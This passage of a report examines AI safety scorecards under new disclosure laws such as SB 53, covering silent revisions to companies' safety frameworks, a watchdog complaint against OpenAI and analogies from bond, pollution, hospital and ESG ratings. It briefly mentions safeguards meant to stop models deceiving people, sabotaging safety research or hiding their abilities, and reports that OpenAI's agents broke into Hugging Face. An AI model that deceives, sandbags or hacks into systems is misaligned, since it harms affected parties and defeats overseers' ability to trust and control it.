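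Guidelight is the one newcomer in the table, with its first grades in August 2026.

### Two scorecards by one person

Zach Stein-Perlman ran both scorecards that lapsed. He explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that he had collected actions AI companies could take to improve safety and evaluated some companies on them. In May 2025 he rewrote the site's content from scratch.

AI Safety Claims was narrower. Stein-Perlman used it to examine whether the results of the dangerous capability tests described in companies' system cards supported the companies' conclusions. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, for example, he objected that OpenAI gave no justification for its claim that its models don't meaningfully help novices create biological threats. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was analysing these tests. He expected to add much more that June, and tentatively planned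 to cover companies' safeguards too.

The dates of the last updates come from the Future of Life Institute, which listed both sites as related work in its July 2026 report. That list is not entirely reliable, because it leaves out the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The institute may have carried some entries over from an earlier report. But the newsletter that accompanied the site, Stein-Perlman's *AI Lab Watch*, also seems to have stopped. The last of its 20 issues came out in September 2025, and no new one had appeared nine months later.

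Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, two weeks after the last update to AI Lab Watch, so the law can't have made the site redundant by producing better information. Stein-Perlman doesn't seem to have stopped because he expected it to, either. He was following the bill, but in his last newsletter issue, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), he wrote that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act seemed to him too weak to make much difference. He added that experts he trusted were more hopeful, and that he deferred to them without really understanding their reasons.

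The issue doesn't mention stopping, but Stein-Perlman had expressed doubts about both projects in earlier posts. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

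His doubts about AI Safety Claims were more basic. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he wrote that he did not expect companies' test results to have much effect on their safeguards or on their decisions to train and release models. He thought the results might help others, such as governments, but didn't really see how. These doubts may well have led him to move on to other work, but he had them while he was still building the site, so they are at most part of the explanation.

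Dependence on one person seems to explain why the updates stopped better than the law does. The two sites graded different things but had the same author, and their updates stopped within about two weeks of each other. Projects with larger teams can continue after people leave, as the Transparency Index did when Klyman left for Google and the AI Safety Index did when two reviewers left its panel.

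The loss of AI Safety Claims was badly timed, because SB 53 now requires large developers to publish risk summaries containing the kind of claims that Stein-Perlman was checking. The AI Safety Index covers some of the same material but doesn't give a verdict on each claim.

AI Lab Watch is no longer active, but it still has a limited use. The Future of Life Institute uses Stein-Perlman's list of companies' safety research as evidence for its Existential Safety grades. The institute's staff add research published since his last update and look for work by companies he never covered.

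### How the surviving graders use the laws

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to three new American laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It picked out the most relevant provisions for each of the index's six domains. The institute had already shown reviewers which parts of the EU's Code of Practice were relevant.

The institute says that this mapping is only context. It sets no thresholds for grades and is not a grading rubric.

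This is reasonable because even a thin framework can comply with SB 53, so a rubric based on the law could give it a high grade. But reviewers may treat the same conduct differently. One might regard a legal duty as the minimum and give no credit for meeting it, while another gives full credit. The institute doesn't publish individual grades, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

Otherwise the index changed little, and its two new indicators do not follow from the disclosure laws. The institute also kept Existential Safety as a separate domain, partly because the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address companies' strategies for existential risk.

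SaferAI was already grading companies' safety frameworks when SB 53 made them compulsory. Stelling and colleagues begin their study by observing that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. They then ask what the frameworks commit companies to do, which matters more when a company can be fined for breaking its commitments.

### Changes that companies don't announce

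A large developer that materially modifies its safety framework must now publish a justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader can learn about a revision from the developer's own account of it.

Louis Yiven Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of 12 companies' frameworks, along with the companies' changelogs and announcements, and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu looked for each older commitment's counterpart in the newer version, recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document, and noted any new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, or what the company must do once a model crosses that threshold.

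Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the commitment, or commitments of that type, without explaining what had happened to them, the change was partially announced. If it didn't mention even the type, the change was silent. This gives two rates:

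strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy doesn't include the unconditional promise to pause. Zhu found 86 material changes since version 2.2, of which 28 were announced, 31 were partially announced and 27 were unannounced. The strict rate counts both partially announced and unannounced changes, and is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate counts only unannounced changes, and is 31% (27 of 86).

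The companies had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs.

| Revision | Newer version dates from | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Before 2026 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Before 2026 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Before 2026 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 2026 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
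| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 2026 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The overall rates differ mostly because the company described about a third of the changes vaguely. It told readers roughly where to look for them but not what they were.

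Companies were also more forthcoming about improvements. Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes across all 12 pairs weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Where companies had published an account, they left 70% of these changes unannounced or only partially announced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs.

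In its earlier framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change. When Google DeepMind replaced its numerical example of a threshold for AI research with a vaguer phrase, it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

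Zhu doesn't infer that companies hide bad news on purpose. The employees who write a changelog may just be proud of what they added. Either way, readers who rely on the changelog miss the bad news.

Longer accounts did not help much. The strict rate tended to fall as a company listed more separate changes (rank correlation −0.58), but its correlation with the length of the account was only −0.24. Eight pairs are too few for either figure to be precise. The surest remedy is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the move to version 3.0. Zhu checked one redlined revision in full and found all five material changes marked. A reader relying on Anthropic's other accounts would have missed or only partly understood two of them.

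Mandatory reporting has also given graders more documents to track. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older policy, and in version 3.0 it moved its commitments on security audits to that framework without mentioning the move in its announcement. A grader who read only the older policy might conclude that Anthropic had dropped the audits. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three. Across all the companies, Zhu also found nine files that a company had replaced with different text under the same web address or version number. Two of these replacements were material.

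#### How far to trust the numbers

The exact percentages depend a good deal on judgement. Zhu designed the rules, settled the disputed cases and used Anthropic's Claude models to classify many of the changes, and no other person classified them independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments, their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Their agreement with Zhu on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That is below the 0.667 usually required for even a tentative conclusion.

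Those disagreements have a fairly small effect on the result. The two models' strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu. Counting changed sections instead of changed commitments has a larger effect. It lowers the strict rate from 64% to 49%, which is still a lot of unexplained change.

Zhu argues that the laws should require companies to list each material change to their frameworks and its direction. SB 53 instead requires a justification for changes, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either with a general statement, such as that it has made its safeguards less prescriptive.

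This improvement seems easy to make, since a company that rewrites its framework presumably knows what it has changed. Companies could still hide important edits among trivial ones, as Zhu acknowledges. The EU's AI Office could measure the problem without a new law, because companies that have signed the Code must send it every update within five business days.

Graders should name the version of a safety disclosure they scored and score it again when the company revises it, because otherwise the company can keep a good score for a promise it has dropped.

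### Accusing a company of breaking the law

If a large developer doesn't follow its own published framework, SB 53 also lets watchdogs accuse it of breaking the law, not just give it a low grade.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law less than six weeks after the law took effect. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. It was the first model OpenAI placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity.

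OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent those models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model, apparently without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on its tests and internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

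The Midas Project replied that it doubted OpenAI could prove the new model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on proxies. The group also argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The second argument is stronger. OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but a promise is worth less if the company can decide what it means once it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 already gives developers a way to change a framework openly. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, made much the same point and said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode's founder later sat on the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index panel.

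SaferAI awards companies more points for precise commitments, but the dispute gives them a reason to stay vague, because a prosecutor could more easily prove that a company had broken a precise commitment. OpenAI's defence relied partly on the vagueness of its own text.

A complaint may also go unanswered. The Attorney General's office, which alone can enforce SB 53, told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI nine months later was about the Hugging Face hack, not the complaint. A grader can publish a verdict without anyone's permission, but the verdict has no legal force.

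Zhu's data could lead to similar complaints. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and xAI published no account of the revision. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law. SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, and Zhu applies the term to single commitments, whereas the law applies it to the whole framework. But the Attorney General could ask xAI for its justification, and a scorecard could record whether the public ever sees it.

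### Did the laws cause any of this?

Seven scorecards over 16 months are far too few to measure the effect of a law, and the two that lapsed should count as one event because one person ran both. The best-documented decline in companies' cooperation, their growing reluctance to write reports for the Transparency Index, began too early to be a clear effect of mandatory reporting. The Index's team approached companies in April 2025, before any of the three dates, although companies may already have been preparing for the EU's rules.

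Zhu offers the only direct comparison of companies' conduct before and after SB 53. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that companies completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed later. By this measure, companies were slightly less open about the later revisions, which they had to justify. But the two groups contain different companies, and Zhu makes no causal claim.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, so we can compare each company's record before and after the start of 2026. The share of changes that Anthropic made silently or announced only partially rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined share was 61% (68 of 111 changes) before 2026 and 63% (71 of 113) afterwards. These figures don't show a large effect of the law on how clearly companies explain their revisions.

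Other events could have kept the graders working. In the same months, companies released models that could find and exploit software flaws on their own, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Either would have increased demand for outside scrutiny even without new laws. Guidelight published its first grades in the month EU enforcement began, which was also the month after the hack.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published new grades after SB 53 took effect, and they still found much to criticise. This suggests that mandatory reporting did not quickly make scorecards unnecessary. But it is too early to say that scorecards have outlasted mandatory reporting, because much of the reporting has barely started. California's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2027, and New York's law takes effect in January of that year. The current gap between editions of the Transparency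 Index won't become its longest until after July 2027.

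## What happened to private ratings in other industries when disclosure became compulsory

Bond ratings have existed alongside mandatory reporting for about ninety years, and AI scorecards for little more than one. Private raters have also graded factories, internet companies, hospitals and large corporations, mostly on matters that these organisations must also report by law. Some of these ratings still exist, and others have disappeared.

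### Bond ratings

In 1909 John Moody, an American publisher, graded most listed railroad bonds by letter, from Aaa for the safest down to E, and sold the grades to investors in manuals. The Cato Institute counts four firms publishing bond ratings by the late 1920s. By 1928 ratings covered 98% of US corporate debt.

Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that public information explained most of Moody's grades, but investors still reacted to them. They collected prices for more than 500 railroad bonds from before and after his book came out. When Moody graded a bond lower than investors had expected, its yield (the return buyers demand) rose by about 3–5%, according to their summary for the Hoover Institution. A bond that had yielded 4% would then have yielded 4.12–4.20%. No regulation referred to ratings in 1909, so the rise must have come from investors who changed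 their minds about the risk.

This is encouraging for groups that grade AI developers, which also work mostly from public documents. People who don't have time to read those documents may pay for a careful reading of them.

The Securities Act of 1933 required most companies that sold securities to the public to register them and publish the important financial facts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 added regular reports for companies traded on exchanges and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules. Like SB 53, both laws gave readers more information but no grades, and left them to judge the companies for themselves.

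Ratings survived the new laws, but regulators had already begun to use them in their own rules. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, started to use ratings in the rules for valuing banks' bonds. In 1936 his office banned banks from buying bonds that the "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, according to the Mercatus Center. Banks therefore had to consider a bond's rating even if they thought it was wrong.

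The agencies later began to charge the companies that issued bonds instead of the investors who bought them. Voznyuk (2015) describes how this tempts agencies to inflate ratings for fear of losing customers. The SEC limited that kind of competition by officially recognising certain agencies, but this also gave them less reason to improve. White recounts in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that the US government sued Standard & Poor's for fraud in February 2013 over its ratings of mortgage securities from 2004 to 2007. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had already ordered a review of how much regulators rely on ratings.

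Bond ratings probably lasted into the 1930s because investors found them useful, and mandatory disclosure gave the raters better information. After 1936, we can't tell how much ratings survived because they were useful and how much because of legal demand, so a rating's long life is weak evidence that it is still informative.

### Pollution

For pollution, mandatory disclosure came before private ratings. In 1986, two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories have to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

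The weight of a chemical release is a poor guide to its danger, though. Suppose factory A releases 100,000 pounds of a mild chemical, and factory B releases 2,000 pounds of one that is 100 times as toxic. A releases 50 times as much by weight, but B's release is twice as toxic overall because it is equivalent to 200,000 pounds of A's chemical.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an American nonprofit, built a website called Scorecard to do this kind of conversion. The fund's *Giant Step For Public's Right-To-Know About Chemical Hazards* announced rankings of 17,000 facilities and 2,000 counties, with street maps of local pollution. The site opened in April 1998, and visitors could rank polluters by 40 criteria and fax those at the top (Environmental Defense Fund, *Toxics Release Inventory Shows Need For Pollution Prevention*). Scorecard later added estimates of the cancer risk from each factory's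 air emissions.

Scorecard could only interpret releases using existing science. For 81% of the chemicals released into the air, too little public information was available to assess the risk to human health. People could look up in the inventory how much of these chemicals a factory had released, but no ranking could show how dangerous those releases were.

The site was still running in November 2003, when Environmental Defense Fund used it to publicise an analysis of 2001 data (*Environmental Defense Still Shining Bright Light On Polluting Companies*, 2003). By May 2015, the Ecology Center listed it at an address belonging to GoodGuide, a service that rated consumer products. The site has since closed, and SERC's *Scorecard*, a guide for teachers, refers readers to a similar EPA tool but doesn't explain the closure.

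Scorecard's rating ended while the mandatory reporting continued. The EPA's own tool may have made Scorecard less necessary. Maintenance may also have been a problem, because someone had to process new data every year and keep up with research on thousands of chemicals, and no one was legally required to do that work.

#### Do companies respond to a bad rating?

Researchers can also use the inventory to test whether private ratings change what companies do, because it measures emissions separately from the ratings. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) did this for several hundred firms, using environmental ratings by KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. KLD had started rating many more firms without being asked to by them, so the study could follow what happened after a firm's first unsolicited rating.

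Firms that KLD first rated poorly later improved more than firms it had rated better or never rated. The improvement came mainly from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that had cheap ways to improve. Firms with better first ratings did not differ significantly from unrated ones.

Heavy polluters have more room to improve, so some might have cut their emissions anyway. Still, the result suggests that regulation and private ratings can reinforce each other. A poorly rated firm in a regulated industry has more reason to worry that officials will read its rating. Groups that grade AI developers can't run a similar test yet, because no authority publishes regular measurements of how safely each company behaves.

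### Government requests for users' data

Starting in 2011, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, graded internet companies in an annual report called *Who Has Your Back?* The EFF gave stars for policies such as requiring a warrant before handing over messages and telling users when the government requested their data. Only public policies counted, so a company could not quietly weaken a practice and keep its star.

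The grades rose quickly. Two companies earned every star in 2013 and nine did in 2014, even though EFF had made the criteria somewhat stricter. By 2015, EFF considered its earlier criteria industry standards, so it merged them into a single star and added four harder categories. In EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2017), all 26 companies earned the merged star. Sixteen promised to notify users before handing over data, and 12 promised to ask a judge to review every gag order attached to a national security letter, a secret FBI demand for information.

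The series began two years before Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. EFF itself calls the public debate that followed a major catalyst for the changes, so we can't attribute all of them to the star ratings.

EFF only used criteria that at least one technology company already met, which made it hard for the others to call a criterion impractical. SaferAI's peer ceiling serves the same purpose. EFF's rule also meant that its standard could never be higher than the best existing practice.

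American law did not make most of these disclosures compulsory while the series ran, but it did create new options, and EFF credited companies for using them. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 let companies request judicial review of gag orders, and EFF then offered a star to companies that promised to request it every time.

In 2018 EFF changed the subject of its ratings from requests for users' data to government demands that platforms remove content. It graded 16 companies in five new categories, and Facebook and Instagram got one star each. EFF (2019) then tightened the criteria again, and only Reddit earned all six stars. The 2019 edition seems to have been the last, and EFF does not appear to have given a reason for stopping.

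Success could explain why EFF left its original subject, since the baseline star no longer distinguished between companies. It doesn't explain the end of the series very well, because 15 of the 16 companies still fell short in 2019. Mandatory disclosure doesn't explain it well either. The EU's Digital Services Act turned some of EFF's criteria into law by requiring platforms to report on their content moderation, explain removals to users and handle complaints, but it has applied in full only since February 2024, more than four years after EFF's last edition.

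EFF did explain why it withdrew a different project, the Secure Messaging Scorecard of 2014. After several years of feedback and a user study, EFF concluded that the format "dangerously oversimplified" the question of which messaging app is secure. An app that suits one person may be dangerous for another. On the archived page, EFF also warns readers not to rely on the scorecard because many of the apps have changed, some for the better and some for the worse. An old table of AI models is unreliable for the same reason.

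EFF has moved from grading promises to trying to get them enforced. In April 2026 it asked the attorneys general of California and New York to investigate Google for deceptive trade practices. Google promises to email users before it gives their information to a government agency, but in May 2025 it gave a doctoral student's details to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and told him later the same day. According to EFF, Google's outside counsel explained that when the company has missed a government deadline, it sometimes hands over the data and notifies the user on the same day, which Google calls "simultaneous notice".

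The complaint resembles the Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI broke its safety framework, but relies on general consumer law. A written promise can become a legal risk even if no special disclosure law covers the company.

### Hospitals

Large employers and other buyers of health care founded the Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit, in 2000. Since 2012 it has given most general hospitals a letter grade for safety twice a year. The fall 2026 grades used 22 measures from federal data and Leapfrog's voluntary survey, according to WLRN's *43 Florida hospitals earn Leapfrog's straight-A recognition for patient safety* (2026).

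In 2003 Congress made it compulsory in effect for hospitals to report certain quality data, by giving those that did not smaller increases in their payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Medicare has published hospitals' results since 2005, and in 2016 it began to rate each hospital from one to five stars. Leapfrog therefore faces a government rating as well as government data, and few of the other private raters have faced both.

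The Leapfrog Group's hospital survey has continued despite compulsory disclosure. In July 2026 the group announced record participation, with more than 2,400 hospitals that hold over 80% of the country's inpatient beds (The Leapfrog Group, 2026). It gave part of the credit to regional business coalitions, which urge local hospitals to respond. Hospitals will probably care about their grades if the employers who buy their services read them, even though the nonprofit's opinion alone may not matter much to them.

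It is harder to tell whether the grades make hospitals safer. The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that the rate of one kind of bloodstream infection has halved since fall 2022. But the rate was at a peak then, and Medicare was also publishing hospitals' infection rates.

#### The penalty for silence

Leapfrog's most serious problem has been what to do about hospitals that don't answer the survey. Suppose a grader gives equal weight to ten measures, five from Medicare and five from a survey. A hospital scores 80 out of 100 on each Medicare measure but skips the survey. If the grader counts the blanks as zeros, the hospital gets

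(5 × 80 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 40

If the grader ignores the blanks, the hospital gets 80. If it would have scored 60 on the survey measures, its score should be 70. Ignoring the blanks therefore lets a hospital gain by hiding its weaknesses, though counting them as zeros makes a fairly good hospital look terrible.

Five South Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare sued Leapfrog for giving the lowest scores to hospitals that did not take part. On 6 March 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled that the method had "no scientific basis" and broke Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026). He ordered Leapfrog to remove the five hospitals' grades.

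Leapfrog went further and removed the grades of every hospital that had skipped its last two surveys, more than 400 in all (TechTarget, *Leapfrog*, 2026). In the fall it graded 2,366 hospitals and listed another 447, or 16% of the total, as "Grade Not Assigned" (Castro, *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*, 2026). Middlebrooks refused in June to change his decision, and Leapfrog was still appealing in November.

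*Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* warned that the decision put ratings everywhere at risk, from Amazon's to Moody's. That probably exaggerates the reach of one trial judge's reading of one state's law. But the judge objected to treating missing information as bad performance, which many graders do. The economists' argument about disclosure also depends on readers treating it that way.

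The ruling also provides a rough test of that argument. From March, a hospital that skipped the survey could expect no grade instead of a bad one, so it risked less by not taking part. Participation still reached a record a few months later. Perhaps pressure from employers matters more than the penalty, or perhaps hospitals expected Leapfrog to win its appeal.

### Corporate sustainability

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as carbon emissions, working conditions and the independence of the board. Investors use them to choose shares or to avoid companies they disapprove of.

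The EU first required large companies to report on such matters in a 2014 directive. It greatly extended the requirements in 2022, but has since delayed and narrowed them. As companies publish more of the facts themselves, we might expect investors to need the raters less, or at least expect the raters to agree with each other more.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, measured how far six ESG raters agreed. The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with above 0.9 for credit ratings from different agencies. The researchers then sorted the raters' indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three parts.

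| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges working conditions by staff turnover, another by lawsuits from employees | 56% |
| Scope | One rater counts lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

Raters who liked a company overall also tended to score it higher in individual categories. The same could happen on the AI Safety Index panel, where reviewers grade several domains of a company they already have an opinion about.

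The correlations between AI scorecards, from 0.54 to 0.71, are similar to those between ESG raters, but they are much less reliable because they come from only five to seven companies. The finding that weights explain only a small share of the disagreement between ESG raters is more useful to AI graders. Arguments about whether a domain should count for a sixth or a quarter of the total may matter less than arguments about what counts as evidence of good safety testing.

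More disclosure doesn't seem to make rating agencies agree. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) compared different agencies' ESG ratings of the same companies and found that the ratings moved further apart when a company disclosed more. This held when comparing each company with itself over time, and when comparing companies in countries that had just made ESG reporting compulsory with companies elsewhere. The second comparison makes it less likely that the result arises only because controversial companies choose to disclose more.

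The raters disagreed more about outcomes, such as emissions, than about policies, and disclosure increased disagreement about outcomes more than disagreement about policies. One plausible reason is that raters who know almost nothing about a company make similar assumptions, but when it publishes 200 pages, each rater can focus on different passages.

If AI follows the same pattern, mandatory reporting will make the scorecards disagree more. They would still be useful, since readers could learn from why two graders reached different conclusions about the same system card, but it would be harder to treat any one grade as definitive.

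ESG ratings survived, and the EU eventually decided to regulate the raters too. Its ESG Ratings Regulation has applied since 2 July 2026, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises raters under it. Raters already active in the EU had to apply for authorisation by 2 November, according to Linklaters. They must disclose information about their products and methods, and separate their rating work from certain other activities, such as consulting. In *ESG Ratings Regulation*, the Austrian regulator FMA lists the aims as transparency, comparability and quality.

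The regulation lets raters choose their own methods, so their ratings will probably still differ, but investors should find it easier to see why. The rule about separating activities would also be sensible for AI graders, given SaferAI's work for G42.

### Why some ratings lasted

| Rating | Main readers | What the law supplied | What became of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond ratings | Investors, later bank regulators | Financial reports | Continued and became part of regulation |
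| Scorecard | Residents and campaigners | Pounds of each chemical released | Closed |
| *Who Has Your Back?* | Internet users and campaigners | Little until after it stopped | Changed subject in 2018, no edition found after 2019 |
| Leapfrog's grades | Employers and patients | Quality data and an official star rating | Continued, with fewer hospitals since 2026 |
| ESG ratings | Investors | Sustainability reports | Continued under official supervision |

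Mandatory disclosure did not clearly end a private rating in any of the five cases. Readers still needed someone to interpret the facts that companies had to publish. Raters also got better material for free, and Scorecard could not have existed without the disclosure law.

The clearest difference between the ratings that lasted and those that didn't is who used them. Investors and employers make large purchases repeatedly and lose money when they choose badly. Someone who looks up a nearby factory may be horrified by what they find, but they probably won't look it up again next month, and they can't easily get away from the air pollution.

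Whether a rating lasts also depends on how much the rater relies on it. Moody's would lose a large part of its revenue if it stopped rating bonds, whereas EFF and the Environmental Defense Fund could each drop a scorecard and continue their other work. A nonprofit's scorecard draws on the same staff and money as its lawsuits and campaigns, so the nonprofit may drop it even when it is working well.

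A private rating can survive competition from an official one. Leapfrog's hospital ratings have coexisted with Medicare's star ratings for ten years. The EPA's tool may have helped to end Scorecard, but Scorecard, unlike Leapfrog, had no group of buyers supporting it.

Bond ratings were a guide for investors until bank regulators used them to restrict what banks could own. That kept the ratings in demand but also made them harder to abandon when they were wrong. EFF, which had once rewarded companies for making a certain kind of promise, later based a legal complaint on a promise of the same kind.

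Five cases can't establish any of this firmly. They are also cases that people wrote about, whereas many short-lived ratings must have disappeared without anyone recording why.

### How AI differs

Leapfrog could drop 447 hospitals and still publish a useful guide to the remaining 2,366, but there are very few AI companies to grade. Four of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index did not answer its survey, and they ranked in the bottom four places. If the Future of Life Institute had to leave these four out of the index, the average score would rise from 1.27 to 1.83 without any company becoming safer.

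The index's reviewers look at public evidence on silent companies, which is fairer than automatically giving them zeros. Graders should still distinguish finding no information about a company from judging it unsafe, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does.

Grading so few companies also makes it hard to know whether grading works. Chatterji and Toffel needed several hundred firms to find their effect. With nine companies, one change of leadership at Meta can move the averages as much as anything the graders do.

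AI models change much faster than bonds or factories. A bond's terms stay the same until it matures, and a factory tends to release similar chemicals from one year to the next, so Scorecard's two-year-old data was still useful in 2003. OpenAI and Anthropic have already replaced the models that the December 2025 Transparency Index graded. Safety frameworks last longer than models, but companies rewrite them too. Organizations that grade AI developers therefore have to redo more of their work for each edition, which makes a scorecard expensive to keep up to date.

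Legally required reports help AI graders less than they helped pollution graders. Scorecard could compare 17,000 facilities because they all reported pollution in pounds. SB 53 doesn't provide a common unit, so AI graders still have to create one.

The main AI graders depend largely on donations and research grants. They don't need the companies they grade as customers, so they avoid the conflict of interest that damaged the credit rating agencies. But like EFF and the Environmental Defense Fund, they have no paying readers who would need a replacement if their scorecards ended. Donors also have their own priorities and can lose interest.

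Businesses that buy AI models, and insurers that cover them, are the most likely equivalents of Leapfrog's employers. They could pay for a grade before signing a contract. But they would mostly want to know about risks to themselves, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes their files. Graders who focus on catastrophic risks may therefore still need donors, even if other graders find paying customers.
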